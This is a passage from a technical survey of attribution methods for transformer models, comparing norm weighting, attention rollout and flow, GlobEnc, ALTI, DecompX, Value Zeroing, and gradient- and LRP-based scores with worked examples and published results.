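The sinks with ordinary values are a problem for norm weighting. Setting their values to zero changed the final vectors substantially, so in that sense their high scores were justified. But replacing their values with ones from another image had a much smaller effect, so these sinks seem to add roughly the same vector whatever the image shows, as a bias term would. A saliency map based on norms would mark such a patch as important even though its content hardly matters.

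A short value vector can also affect the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied decoder language models, where the sink is usually the first token. The sink's short value vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. As they shrank this vector towards zero in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights. Fesser and colleagues saw little change from a similar edit in vision transformers, so the result may not apply to encoders.

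### Vectors that cancel

Norm weighting treats every transformed value as if it added to the output, but vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a head attends to three tokens and its output is (0, 0.2):

| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Transformed value | (4, 0) | (−4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Norm-weighted attention | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
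| Share of the output | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Token 3 supplies the whole output but has the lowest norm-weighted score. The last row uses the measure that Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose, which projects each weighted vector onto the head's output o:

c_j = α_j f(x_j)·o / ‖o‖²

These scores sum to one, and a token whose vector opposes the output gets a negative score. Ferrando and colleagues also object that lengths ignore direction, and that a few components of BERT's vectors are so large that they dominate any Euclidean length. They score a token by how close its vector is to the output, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences between components. This gives the same last row in this example. However, their score can't be negative, so a vector that opposes the output and one that is unrelated to it can both get zero.

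The norm-weighted scores in the example are meaningful, because ‖α_j f(x_j)‖ is exactly how far the head's output moves when token j's value alone is set to zero and the attention weights are left unchanged. Setting token 1's value to zero changes the output from (0, 0.2) to (−1.6, 0.2), a distance of 1.6. Setting the values of tokens 1 and 2 to zero together doesn't change the output at all. Norm weighting therefore measures the effect of removing one token at a time, while the projection divides the output that the head actually produced among the tokens.

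Cancellation seems to matter in trained models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine between a transformed value and the layer's output was about 0.01, so vectors oppose the output nearly as often as they support it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also removed tokens from four decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters by setting their values to zero in every layer, leaving the sinks in place. Norm weighting identified the important tokens better than raw attention did, and the projection was better than both. Accounting for direction improved the results more than accounting for length had. Because the test removes many tokens at once, it favours a score that accounts for cancellation. Cunningham and Muça Cirone expect the measure to work for encoders too, but didn't test any.

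### Lengths taken head by head

Vectors from different heads can cancel too, so it matters whether we take lengths before or after adding the vectors. Suppose a layer has two heads, which produce (2, 0) and (−2, 0.5) for token A and (0.6, 0) each for token B. The average length per head is 2.03 for A and 0.6 for B, so A ranks first. But the layer adds the vectors, and the sum is longer for B (1.2) than for A (0.5).

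Researchers use both versions. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) computes the length in each head and then averages the lengths. Kobayashi and colleagues add the heads' vectors before taking the length when they extract word alignments from a layer, but average the separate lengths in their layer-by-layer results for BERT.

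Their conclusion about [SEP] holds either way. If every head adds little from [SEP], so does the layer, because a sum of vectors can't be longer than the sum of their lengths. The comparison with ordinary tokens, which make up about 89% of the tokens, is less certain. The BERT results add up the lengths of these tokens' vectors without allowing for cancellation between tokens or heads, which can make their joint contribution look larger than it is.

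### Length and the readout

A head's output matters for saliency only through its effect on the class score. With the readout w = (1, −1), a token whose transformed value is (5, 5) contributes nothing to the score, although its vector has a length of about 7.1. A token with the shorter vector (0.5, −0.5) contributes 1 before multiplication by its attention weight.

The length of a weighted value vector is the most it could contribute under any readout vector of length one. Norm weighting is therefore reasonable for describing a head when no particular class is of interest. As a saliency score for a class, it can greatly overstate a token's effect, and it can't show whether the token counts for or against that class.

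Projecting onto the head's output doesn't solve this problem. In the three-token head from the single-head derivation, the projection gives the tokens shares of 0.11, 0.60 and 0.29. All three shares are positive, so token 3 helps form the output vector, but it lowers the class score by 0.30.

In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) measured how much the classifier matters in fine-tuned BERT. Their method splits each vector into parts that belong to the input tokens, then carries those parts through every layer and the classifier. In one comparison, they left out the classifier and scored each token by the length of its part of the [CLS] vector.

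They then masked the top-ranked tokens and recorded how far the predicted probability fell, which was much less with the length-based ranking. Leaving out the classifier worsened the results more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks or the bias vectors. In one MNLI example, where BERT predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, earlier methods without the classifier highlighted the words "or bolted". According to Modarressi and colleagues, those words mattered for the contradiction label instead.

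Within a single head, replacing the length with the readout gives the signed contribution from the single-head derivation.

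## The view that the whole encoder layer must be counted

Projection and norm weighting both describe z_i, the vector that the attention heads produce at position i. The next layer receives something else:

x_i(new) = LN(a_i + FFN(a_i)), with a_i = LN(x_i + z_i)

An accurate description of z_i can therefore still describe the layer poorly. Suppose the old vector x_i has length 10 and z_i has length 1. A neighbour that supplies 80% of z_i then supplies less than a tenth of x_i + z_i. The normalisations then stretch some components and shrink others, and the feed-forward block can amplify one token's contribution and suppress another's.

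Since 2020, researchers have proposed several methods that count more of these steps. Most build one matrix per layer, in which entry (i, j) measures how much position j contributes to position i's new vector. They then multiply the matrices to trace the last layer back to the input words.

### Rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema use only the attention weights. They average a layer's heads into one matrix A and write the layer as

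X(new) = X + AX = (A + I)X

where the rows of X are the token vectors and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. Each row of A + I sums to two, so they halve it:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

The half-and-half split follows from assuming that the value and output matrices leave every vector unchanged, so that attention adds as much as the residual connection does. The formula also omits the normalisations and the feed-forward block.

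Rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first, R = Â_L ⋯ Â_1. Each entry of R sums the strengths of all the paths from a position in the last layer to a word in the input. A path's strength is the product of the weights along it, and at each layer the path either stays at the same position or follows an attention weight to another. For a classifier, the [CLS] row of R gives the saliency scores.

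Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. For each input token, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that could pass between that token and the last-layer [CLS] position without exceeding any capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so its strength is its smallest weight instead of the product of its weights. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity, so their strengths can't simply be added. The scores for the input tokens don't sum to one.

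Flow is much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. They found that rollout concentrates on fewer tokens, while flow spreads its scores over the most attended ones. They also suggest building the graph from effective attention. Rollout could use those weights directly, but flow could not, because the weights can be negative and the capacity of an edge in the graph cannot.

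### Two layers worked through

Take a text with the tokens [CLS], "plot" and "dull". In layer 1, "plot" attends mostly to "dull", and in layer 2, [CLS] attends mostly to "plot". Only the [CLS] row of layer 2 matters for the scores:

| Attention from | to [CLS] | to "plot" | to "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, "plot" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, "dull" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
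| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Let r be the residual share, so that Â = (1 − r)A + rI. The adjusted weights are:

| Adjusted weights from | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Layer 1, "plot" | 0.05, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.01, 0.91, 0.08 |
| Layer 1, "dull" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 |

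To get the rollout score of "dull", we multiply the layer 2 row by the last column of layer 1. With r = 0.5 this is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.295. With r = 0.9 it is 0.92 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.052. For attention flow we replace each product with the smaller of its two numbers. The full results are:

| Score | [CLS] | "plot" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
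| Rollout, r = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.205 | 0.295 |
| Rollout, r = 0.9 | 0.884 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Attention flow, r = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Attention flow, r = 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the residual share reverses the order of the two words under rollout. The attention weights are the same in both cases. Multiplying out the product shows why:

Â_2 Â_1 = r² I + r(1 − r)(A_1 + A_2) + (1 − r)² A_2 A_1

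The last term covers paths that use attention in both layers, which is how most of "dull" reaches [CLS]. These paths count as much as paths that use attention once when r = 0.5, but only a ninth as much when r = 0.9. The order reverses at a residual share of about r = 0.74.

The effect grows with depth. In a 12-layer model, a rollout path uses attention 6 times on average if r is 0.5, so rollout describes a network that mixes its tokens repeatedly. If r is 0.9, the average falls to 1.2, and rollout describes a network that mostly leaves its tokens in place.

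### How much each position keeps

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured this share instead of assuming it. They extended norm weighting, which they had introduced a year earlier, to the whole attention block: the heads, the residual connection and the first normalisation.

The residual connection is already a sum, so only the normalisation needs work. If its input y is a sum of parts y_j, then

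LN(y) = Σ_j g(y_j) + β, with g(y_j) = γ ⊙ (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)

Here m(y_j) is the mean of the part's components, s(y) is the standard deviation of the complete vector's components, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. Every part is divided by the same s(y), so the results plus β add up exactly to the output. The split treats s(y) as fixed, although removing a part would change it.

Kobayashi and colleagues then add up the parts that come from other tokens and call the length of this sum the mixing effect. The length of everything that comes from the token itself, through the residual connection or through attention to itself, is the preserving effect. The context-mixing ratio is

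mixing / (mixing + preserving)

They computed it on 992 Wikipedia passages with different steps included. The averages, in per cent, were:

| What the ratio counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Lengths of weighted values | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights with a half-and-half residual | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Lengths with the actual residual | 22.3 | 19.6 |
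| Lengths with the residual and first normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

By this measure, a token's own vector makes up on average about four fifths of the output of BERT's attention block, compared with the half or so assumed in rollout. The share from other tokens ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, so no single residual share would suit every token.

Attention contributes so little because its output vectors are short. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that the value and output matrices together shrink a typical vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base. Heads also tend to give their largest weights to short vectors, such as those for [SEP]. The normalisation's learned scale reduces attention's contribution a little further. In BERT-tiny, where the matrices lengthen vectors instead, the ratio is 37%.

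The ratio also varies with the token in ways that make sense. In the middle and deep layers it is 19–30% for [MASK], which BERT can predict only from context, compared with 15–20% overall. In BERT-base, the ratio is higher for common words than for rare ones. This pattern is stronger in BERT-large, but absent or reversed in versions smaller than BERT-base.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that weak mixing explains why other researchers could overwrite many learned attention patterns with little loss. But the loss isn't always small. In a test by Neely and colleagues, forcing equal attention weights on DistilBERT lowered its MNLI accuracy by 18 points. A vector that supplies a fifth of the length can still carry the information that decides the label.

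### Adding the second normalisation

The 2021 analysis stops halfway through the layer. GlobEnc, by Modarressi and colleagues, continues to the end but deliberately omits what the feed-forward block adds. The block is non-linear, so its output for a sum of vectors differs from the sum of its outputs for each vector, and there is no direct way to divide that output among tokens.

GlobEnc takes each token's part of a_i and passes it through the second normalisation:

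1. Split a_i into parts, one per token, as in the 2021 method.
2. Subtract the mean of each part's components, divide by the standard deviation of the full vector a_i + FFN(a_i), and multiply by the second normalisation's learned scale.
3. Take the length of each result to get the layer's matrix.
4. Multiply the matrices across layers as in rollout, without adding an identity matrix, because the lengths already include the residual.

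The feed-forward block still affects the divisor in step 2, but this divisor is the same for every token's part at a given position, so it can't change which tokens rank highest there. The divisor changes only how much weight that position's row has when rollout combines the layers.

Modarressi and colleagues report that adding only the first normalisation to the analysis sharply reduced agreement with gradient×input, while adding both gave the best agreement they found. They also found that the few components with an unusually large learned scale in one normalisation tend to have an unusually small one in the other. If the first multiplies a component by 3 and the second by 0.3, the two nearly cancel, but a method that stops between them measures a length that this component dominates. The researchers present this cancellation as a likely explanation for the difference in agreement.

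### Distance to the output instead of length

Ferrando and colleagues call their method ALTI, for "Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions". It starts from the same parts of the attention block's output as the 2021 analysis, but drops the assumption that a longer part contributes more. Let T_j be token j's part and y the full output at a position. ALTI measures the Manhattan distance between them, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their components:

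d_j = ‖y − T_j‖₁
c_j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − d_j) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y‖₁ − d_k)

A part gets a score of zero if it is further from the output than the zero vector is. The scores at each position sum to one, and rollout multiplies the score matrices across layers.

For example, three parts might add up to the output (2, 1), whose Manhattan length is 3:

| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
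| Part of the output | (3, 0) | (−2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Euclidean length | 3 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Distance to the output | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| ALTI score | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

Length ranks token 3 last and ALTI ranks it first, because most of token 1's vector only offsets token 2's.

Ferrando and colleagues give a transformer-specific reason to consider direction. The attention block's output vectors point in similar directions, with cosines close to 1 in some models, but the directions of the parts that make them up vary much more, especially in the first layers. Two parts of equal length can therefore relate to the output very differently.

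Distance has its own weakness, which is that it penalises a part for overshooting. A part equal to 2y points in the same direction as the output y and is twice as long, but its distance from y equals the length of y, so it scores zero. A part can overshoot like this only when other parts cancel the excess.

ALTI stops after the first normalisation, which should be a problem if the two normalisations must be counted together. But Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second made almost no difference to how well ALTI identified important tokens. ALTI's use of the Manhattan distance may explain this, because it doesn't square the components and so gives extreme ones less influence than a Euclidean length does. ALTI also leaves out the classifier, so its scores for a text are the same for every class.

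### What the feed-forward block changes

The feed-forward block holds about two thirds of a layer's parameters. Its input vector already mixes information from several tokens, and the block can change how much each one contributes. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to divide the block's output among those tokens.

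The block's two linear maps split into parts easily. The difficulty is the activation function g between them, which acts on one component at a time. Suppose token j supplies u_j to a component and the total is S. Kobayashi and colleagues apply integrated gradients to this single step, with zero as the baseline. The average slope of g between 0 and S is g(S)/S when g(0) = 0, so token j's share of the result is

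u_j · g(S)/S

The shares add up to g(S) exactly, but they can still misrepresent each token's effect. Suppose one token supplies 3 and another supplies −4, so that S = −1. BERT's activation function, GELU, turns −1 into about −0.16, and the shares are 0.48 and −0.63. If the second token had supplied nothing, the component would have been about 3.0. The second token therefore lowered the component by about 3.2, which its share of −0.63 greatly understates.

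Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each step changed the token-to-token maps by taking one minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it. On average, the feed-forward network changed the maps by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, with larger changes in BERT's third layer and its ninth to eleventh layers. The pairs it strengthened most were often pieces of one word or words in a set phrase. This strengthening correlated only weakly, at 0.06 to 0.14, with how often two word pieces occur together.

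The rest of the block then undid much of the change. In most layers the residual vector was more than twice as long as the network's output. The second normalisation also tended to shrink the components in which that output was largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of components with the smallest learned scales, about 8 of BERT-base's 768, the network's effect on the maps fell from 0.21 to 0.09.

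This cancellation makes GlobEnc's omission less serious than one would expect from the parameter count, at least for maps of which token each position draws on. But a map of lengths can't show everything the block does. If the block rotates every token's contribution by the same amount, the map stays the same, even though the class score may change completely.

### Carrying the vectors to the class score

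GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each vector contribution to a single number at the end of each layer, and rollout then multiplies these numbers across layers, so the directions of the vectors are lost. Suppose "dull" reaches [CLS] through two positions, which contribute the vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0.1). Rollout counts two strong paths and adds them, although the vectors nearly cancel and sum to only (0, 0.1).

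DecompX, by Modarressi and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the vectors. It represents the vector at every position as a sum of parts, one for each *input* token, and carries all the parts through the network:

1. At the input, each position's vector consists of one part, its own token's embedding.
2. In each attention head, multiply the parts at position j by the value and output matrices and by α_ij. For each input token, add the results over all heads and positions, then add the part in the residual connection.
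3. Pass the parts through the first normalisation, dividing each by the standard deviation of the full vector.
4. Pass them through the feed-forward block, using g(S)/S as the slope of the activation function, and then through the second residual connection and normalisation.
5. After the last layer, pass the parts of the [CLS] vector through the classifier in the same way.

The classifier turns each part into a signed number for each class, and these numbers sum to the class score. DecompX therefore doesn't need vector lengths, distances or rollout.

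Modarressi and colleagues approximate the activation function with a straight line through the origin that meets the function at the actual input. The line's slope, g(S)/S, is the same one that integrated gradients gives for a single component, so the two analyses of the feed-forward block differ mainly in how they treat the bias vectors.

A bias belongs to no token, but without the biases the parts wouldn't add up to the class score. DecompX divides each bias b among the tokens in proportion to |b·z_k|, where z_k is token k's part at that point, so tokens with long parts that line up with the bias receive more of it. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule after preliminary tests and say others are possible. In their masking tests, the biases made little difference to the ranking, but they affect whether a score is positive or negative.

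DecompX fixes the attention weights, the normalisations' divisors and the activation slopes at their values from the actual run. With these fixed and the biases left out, the class score is a linear function of the embeddings, and a token's DecompX score equals its signed gradient×input in this simplified network. DecompX therefore has no key or query path, like the relevance propagation of Ali and colleagues, and gives a score near zero to a word that acts only by drawing attention away from other words.

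### Zeroing a value vector

Splitting a layer's output into parts always requires some rule for the non-linear steps. Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, needs no such rule because it reruns the layer. For each token j:

1. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head.
2. Keep the queries, the keys and all the attention weights as they were.
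3. Compute the rest of the layer, including both normalisations and the feed-forward block.
4. At each position i, measure the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the new output vector and the original one.

Value Zeroing sets token j's value vector to zero, which shifts a head's output at token i by α_ij f(x_j). Norm weighting measures the length of this vector. Value Zeroing measures how much the shift changes the layer's output at i, and uses that change as the score for i and j. The score is small if the residual vector is long or a normalisation shrinks the affected components.

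Mohebbi and colleagues chose not to remove the token's whole input vector, because this would change its query and key, and therefore the attention weights they wanted to explain. Because their test leaves those weights unchanged, a token such as [SEP] can get a low score even when the head depends on the attention it receives, as with norm weighting.

Cosine distance ignores changes in vector length, but this matters little in BERT because the normalisation at the end of each layer largely fixes that length. The score has no sign and doesn't involve the classifier. It also requires one extra run of each layer per token, so a 100-token text needs 1,200 extra layer runs in BERT-base.

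To get scores for the input words, Mohebbi and colleagues combine the layers using rollout, which brings back the problem that DecompX was designed to avoid. They also leave the residual connection intact, so no entry in a layer's matrix measures what that connection carries. Even a token's score for its own position covers only its attention to itself.

### Whether BERT really mixes so little

Mohebbi and colleagues deliberately left the residual out of the comparison. They object that residuals dominate the context-mixing ratio, and that the vector a residual connection carries already contains context from earlier layers. When Kobayashi and colleagues count that vector as the token's "own", they count this context as if it were the word. In sentences with a masked word, the 2021 scores seemed to show that BERT hardly uses the one word that determines whether the masked word should be singular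 or plural, even though BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time.

The objection is right that a ratio of 18.8% in layer 10 doesn't mean that 81.2% of the vector comes from the word at that position. But the objection doesn't make the ratio wrong as a description of a single layer, and it doesn't apply to the first layer, where the residual carries only the word's own embedding.

Small amounts of mixing also build up. If each of 12 layers preserves 81.2% of the vector it receives, about 8% of the original embedding remains by this route at the end. With a residual share of 0.5, 0.02% would remain. The 8% figure is close to the median of 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured as a token's own share of sensitivity in the last layer. The two figures measure different things and are far apart after the first layer, but both indicate that BERT's final vectors depend mostly on context.

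For saliency, a low ratio is mainly a reason to reject rollout's fixed equal weighting of attention and the residual connection. The small part that attention supplies still matters, because tokens other than [CLS] can reach the [CLS] vector and affect the label only through attention.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Rollout with the fixed half remains in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for image classifiers, applies it unmodified to vision transformers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) studies the rollout matrix itself and makes a narrower claim for it, using "influence" to mean what the matrix passes from one token to another, not how the transformer's hidden vectors develop.

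Other variants change one assumption at a time. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) traces parts of a video through models that handle both images and text. It adds a normalisation designed for visual tokens and gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to those tokens, whereas ordinary rollout weights all heads equally. *RIFT* (2026) keeps the graph but scores each token by its best route instead of adding up all routes. It also describes a generalised attention flow that uses gradients.

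There is some evidence that rollout can work when it includes a realistic residual. According to *RIFT*, Herasimchyk and colleagues used a residual-aware rollout to predict how a token's influence depends on its position in decoder models. The predicted profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the two ends of the text, and they matched the influence measured in pretrained models. This supports the claim that rollout describes the average effect of position, which is weaker than the claim that it can rank the words of one text.

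Cunningham and Muça Cirone extend their projection from one head to a whole attention layer by projecting every head's weighted vectors onto the heads' combined output. The scores then sum to one over all heads and tokens together, so a head that adds little gets little weight. This avoids averaging heads equally, but the scores still describe z_i and leave out the residual connection.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) is closer in aim to DecompX. It represents a decoder as one linear graph and works backwards from the score of the predicted word, so its token scores can be positive or negative. Information Flow Routes, one of the methods it is compared with, also works backwards through the residual connections, but it propagates Manhattan lengths, which can't distinguish support for a prediction from evidence against it.

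## The view that gradients should be the reference

The corrections so far start from the attention weights and add back what the weights leave out. Bastings and Filippova argue for starting from gradients instead. This may seem simpler, because a gradient already passes through the value vectors, the residual connections, the feed-forward blocks and the classifier. Other researchers agree with starting there but have found that gradients also need corrections inside a transformer.

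### The argument from the goal

Bastings and Filippova first ask who wants the explanation and why. They find that in most papers that use attention as explanation, the implied reader is a model developer who wants to know which input words mattered most for one prediction. Such a developer needs faithful scores more than plausible ones. Bastings and Filippova see no reason to use attention for this purpose, because gradients, relevance propagation and removal tests typically cover the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output.

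Bastings and Filippova point out that a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass, in reply to the argument that attention is more practical because it needs no extra computation. Timings by Ali and colleagues on film-review sentences support them, with a prediction taking 0.024 seconds, gradient×input 0.017 and rollout 0.0004. Rollout is much faster, but few developers would notice the difference.

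Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular saliency method and accept that some are unreliable. They also doubt that a list of scores, one per token, can fully explain why a deep non-linear model made a prediction. Their argument shows what kind of method the question calls for, but not whether an existing gradient score answers it well.

### What normalisation does to gradient×input

In a linear model without biases, the signed gradient×input scores add up to the output. Ali and colleagues call this property conservation and use it to check attributions for faults. Attention breaks conservation because of the covariance terms from the single-head derivation, but layer normalisation breaks it more severely.

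The reason is that normalisation ignores scale. If we double the vector s that enters it, the standard deviation doubles too, and the result stays the same. So the output doesn't change as s gets longer, and

s · ∂y/∂s ≈ 0

The sum would be exactly zero if the divisor didn't contain a tiny constant. In BERT, s is the residual vector plus the attention output, x_i + z_i. Any signed score that reaches x_i through the residual connection is therefore matched by a nearly equal score of opposite sign for z_i.

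In a simplified case, two tokens supply the parts (3, 0) and (0, 4) of a vector, the normalisation divides the vector by its length, 5, and the class score is the first component of the result, 0.6. Gradient×input gives the tokens scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero instead of to the class score. Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant, which changes the token scores to 0.6 and 0, so they sum to the class score.

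Removing the first token lowers the class score by 0.6, but removing the second raises it from 0.6 to 1, because the second token was making the divisor larger. Gradient×input estimated the second token's effect almost correctly, and the repair removes that estimate.

### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues do the same inside attention. They present it as a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it added. An attention head is also linear once its attention weights are treated as constants. To implement this, a programmer blocks the gradient at the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, then runs ordinary gradient×input.

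For a single head, only the value path of the gradient remains. Multiplying it by the input gives α_j w·W_V x_j, the token's signed contribution without the value bias. We can also write this in terms of the transformed value. Let u be the gradient of the class score at the layer's attention output, so that w = W_Oᵀu, and leave the bias out of f(x_j). Then

α_j w·W_V x_j = α_j u·f(x_j) = ‖u‖ · ‖α_j f(x_j)‖ · cos θ_j

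where θ_j is the angle between u and the transformed value. The middle factor is norm-weighted attention. Since ‖u‖ is the same for every token, a repaired gradient and a corrected attention weight differ within a head only by the cosine, which says how far the token's vector points towards the class.

In the three-token head from the single-head derivation, the cosines are 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71, so the norm-weighted and constant-weight scores differ only in the sign of token 3's score.

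Ali and colleagues tested the two repairs separately on transformer classifiers that start from BERT's embeddings. They began with a text made of unknown-word tokens, put the real tokens back from the highest score down, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Higher is better:

| Score | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
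| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.663 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.659 |
| Gradient×input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Constant divisors | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Even unrepaired gradients did far better than attention or rollout here, which supports Bastings and Filippova's view. Most of the further gain came from the normalisation repair. Treating attention weights as constants helped only a little, and on full film reviews it did slightly worse than plain gradient×input.

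The repairs mattered more in a second test, which removed the lowest-scoring tokens first and measured error as the squared change in the output. On film-review sentences, the error was 2.10 for gradient×input, 1.78 with constant divisors and 1.56 with both repairs. The classifier was only 81.3% accurate on those sentences, well below what a fully fine-tuned BERT usually reaches, so gains of this size may not carry over to stronger classifiers.

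### A rule for the softmax

If the weights are constants, no relevance reaches the queries and keys that produced them. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this avoids the non-linear part of attention instead of explaining it. Their method gives half of a head's relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. It then passes the weights' half back to the softmax scores s_j:

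R(s_j) = s_j (R(α_j) − α_j Σ_k R(α_k))

The rule comes from a linear approximation of the softmax at the actual scores. Achtibat and colleagues note that when all N scores are zero, the softmax still gives each token a weight of 1/N. They therefore assign part of the softmax's output to a bias term instead of to any token.

For a single linear head, R(α_j) is half of α_j g_j. Substituting this into the rule gives R(s_j) = ½ s_j α_j(g_j − y), half the score times its gradient. The method divides this equally between query and key, so apart from biases token j ends up with

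½ α_j g_j + ¼ s_j α_j(g_j − y)

Ordinary gradient×input has the same two terms with the coefficients ½ and ¼ replaced by 1. So within one head AttnLRP is gradient×input with less weight on the key and query paths, and the constant-weight rule drops those paths altogether. In the three-token head, the scores are:

| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in y when the token's vector is set to zero | 0.07 | 0.32 | −0.12 |
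| Gradient×input | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.34 |
| AttnLRP | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Constant weights | 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

Holding the weights constant gets every sign right here. The errors come from the key path, which multiplies the gradient by s_j, even though the zero point of s_j is arbitrary. Suppose the token vectors share a component that adds 2 to every s_j without changing the values. The softmax cancels this shift, so the weights and the output stay the same, but token 3's AttnLRP score moves from 0.01 to −0.15.

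One small example can't settle which rule works better in BERT. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared both with the change in the class score when they masked one token out of the attention. The average Pearson correlations for fine-tuned BERT-base were:

| Score | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
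| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Constant weights | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On the short sentences, constant weights matched the masking test far better than AttnLRP's rule did, with the largest gains in the middle and late layers. This is a little surprising, because masking a token shifts its attention to the other tokens, and constant weights ignore that shift. A likely reason is that masking pushes a token's score towards minus infinity, while the factor s_j describes moving the score to zero, which increases attention to a token whose score is negative.

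The results are mixed. When You and colleagues removed many tokens in descending order of score, AttnLRP lowered the output more than constant weights did on the short sentences, but less on the full reviews. They rescaled every map to sum to one, which flips the signs in any map with a negative sum and may have distorted some of the correlations.

A second objection, from You et al., is that the equal split gives different results depending on how a product is grouped. If a program computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, halving the relevance at each multiplication gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. In a digit classifier with attention but no softmax, the two orders of multiplication gave AttnLRP maps with a correlation of only 0.79, though the classifiers were mathematically identical. A softmax prevents this regrouping, so the experiment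 doesn't show how much the problem matters in BERT.

Results outside text are also mixed. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that AttnLRP retains only 0.29 of the relevance in vision transformers, compared with 0.82 for constant weights, but locates objects better on one standard model. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which treats genes as tokens, reports that the choice of rule hardly mattered for one model, where the two rules' rankings of genes from the same cell had a correlation of 0.999.

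### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Another group of methods multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight. For one linear head this gives α_j g_j, which is nearly the constant-weight score. The two differ because the value bias b_V adds the same amount, w·b_V, to every g_j, so the product contains a term α_j w·b_V, which is raw attention rescaled.

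The attention weight supplies the pair of positions and how much passed between them. The gradient supplies the class and everything that happens above the head. Three versions appeared at about the same time:

- *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) averages the gradient while scaling the attention matrix up from zero, as integrated gradients does for embeddings. If everything above the head were linear, the averaging would change nothing. The intermediate matrices have rows that sum to less than one, which no softmax produces.
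- Grad-SAM, by Barkan and colleagues, sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies by the weights, and combines the results over all layers and heads.
- Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), by Chefer and colleagues, also drops negative gradients. It averages the products over heads, adds an identity matrix for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together as in rollout.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested several such scores on fine-tuned BERT. They masked the top 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averaged the fall in the model's output for the class, so higher is better. SHAP, in the last row, estimates each word's effect by hiding many different sets of words:

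| Score | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
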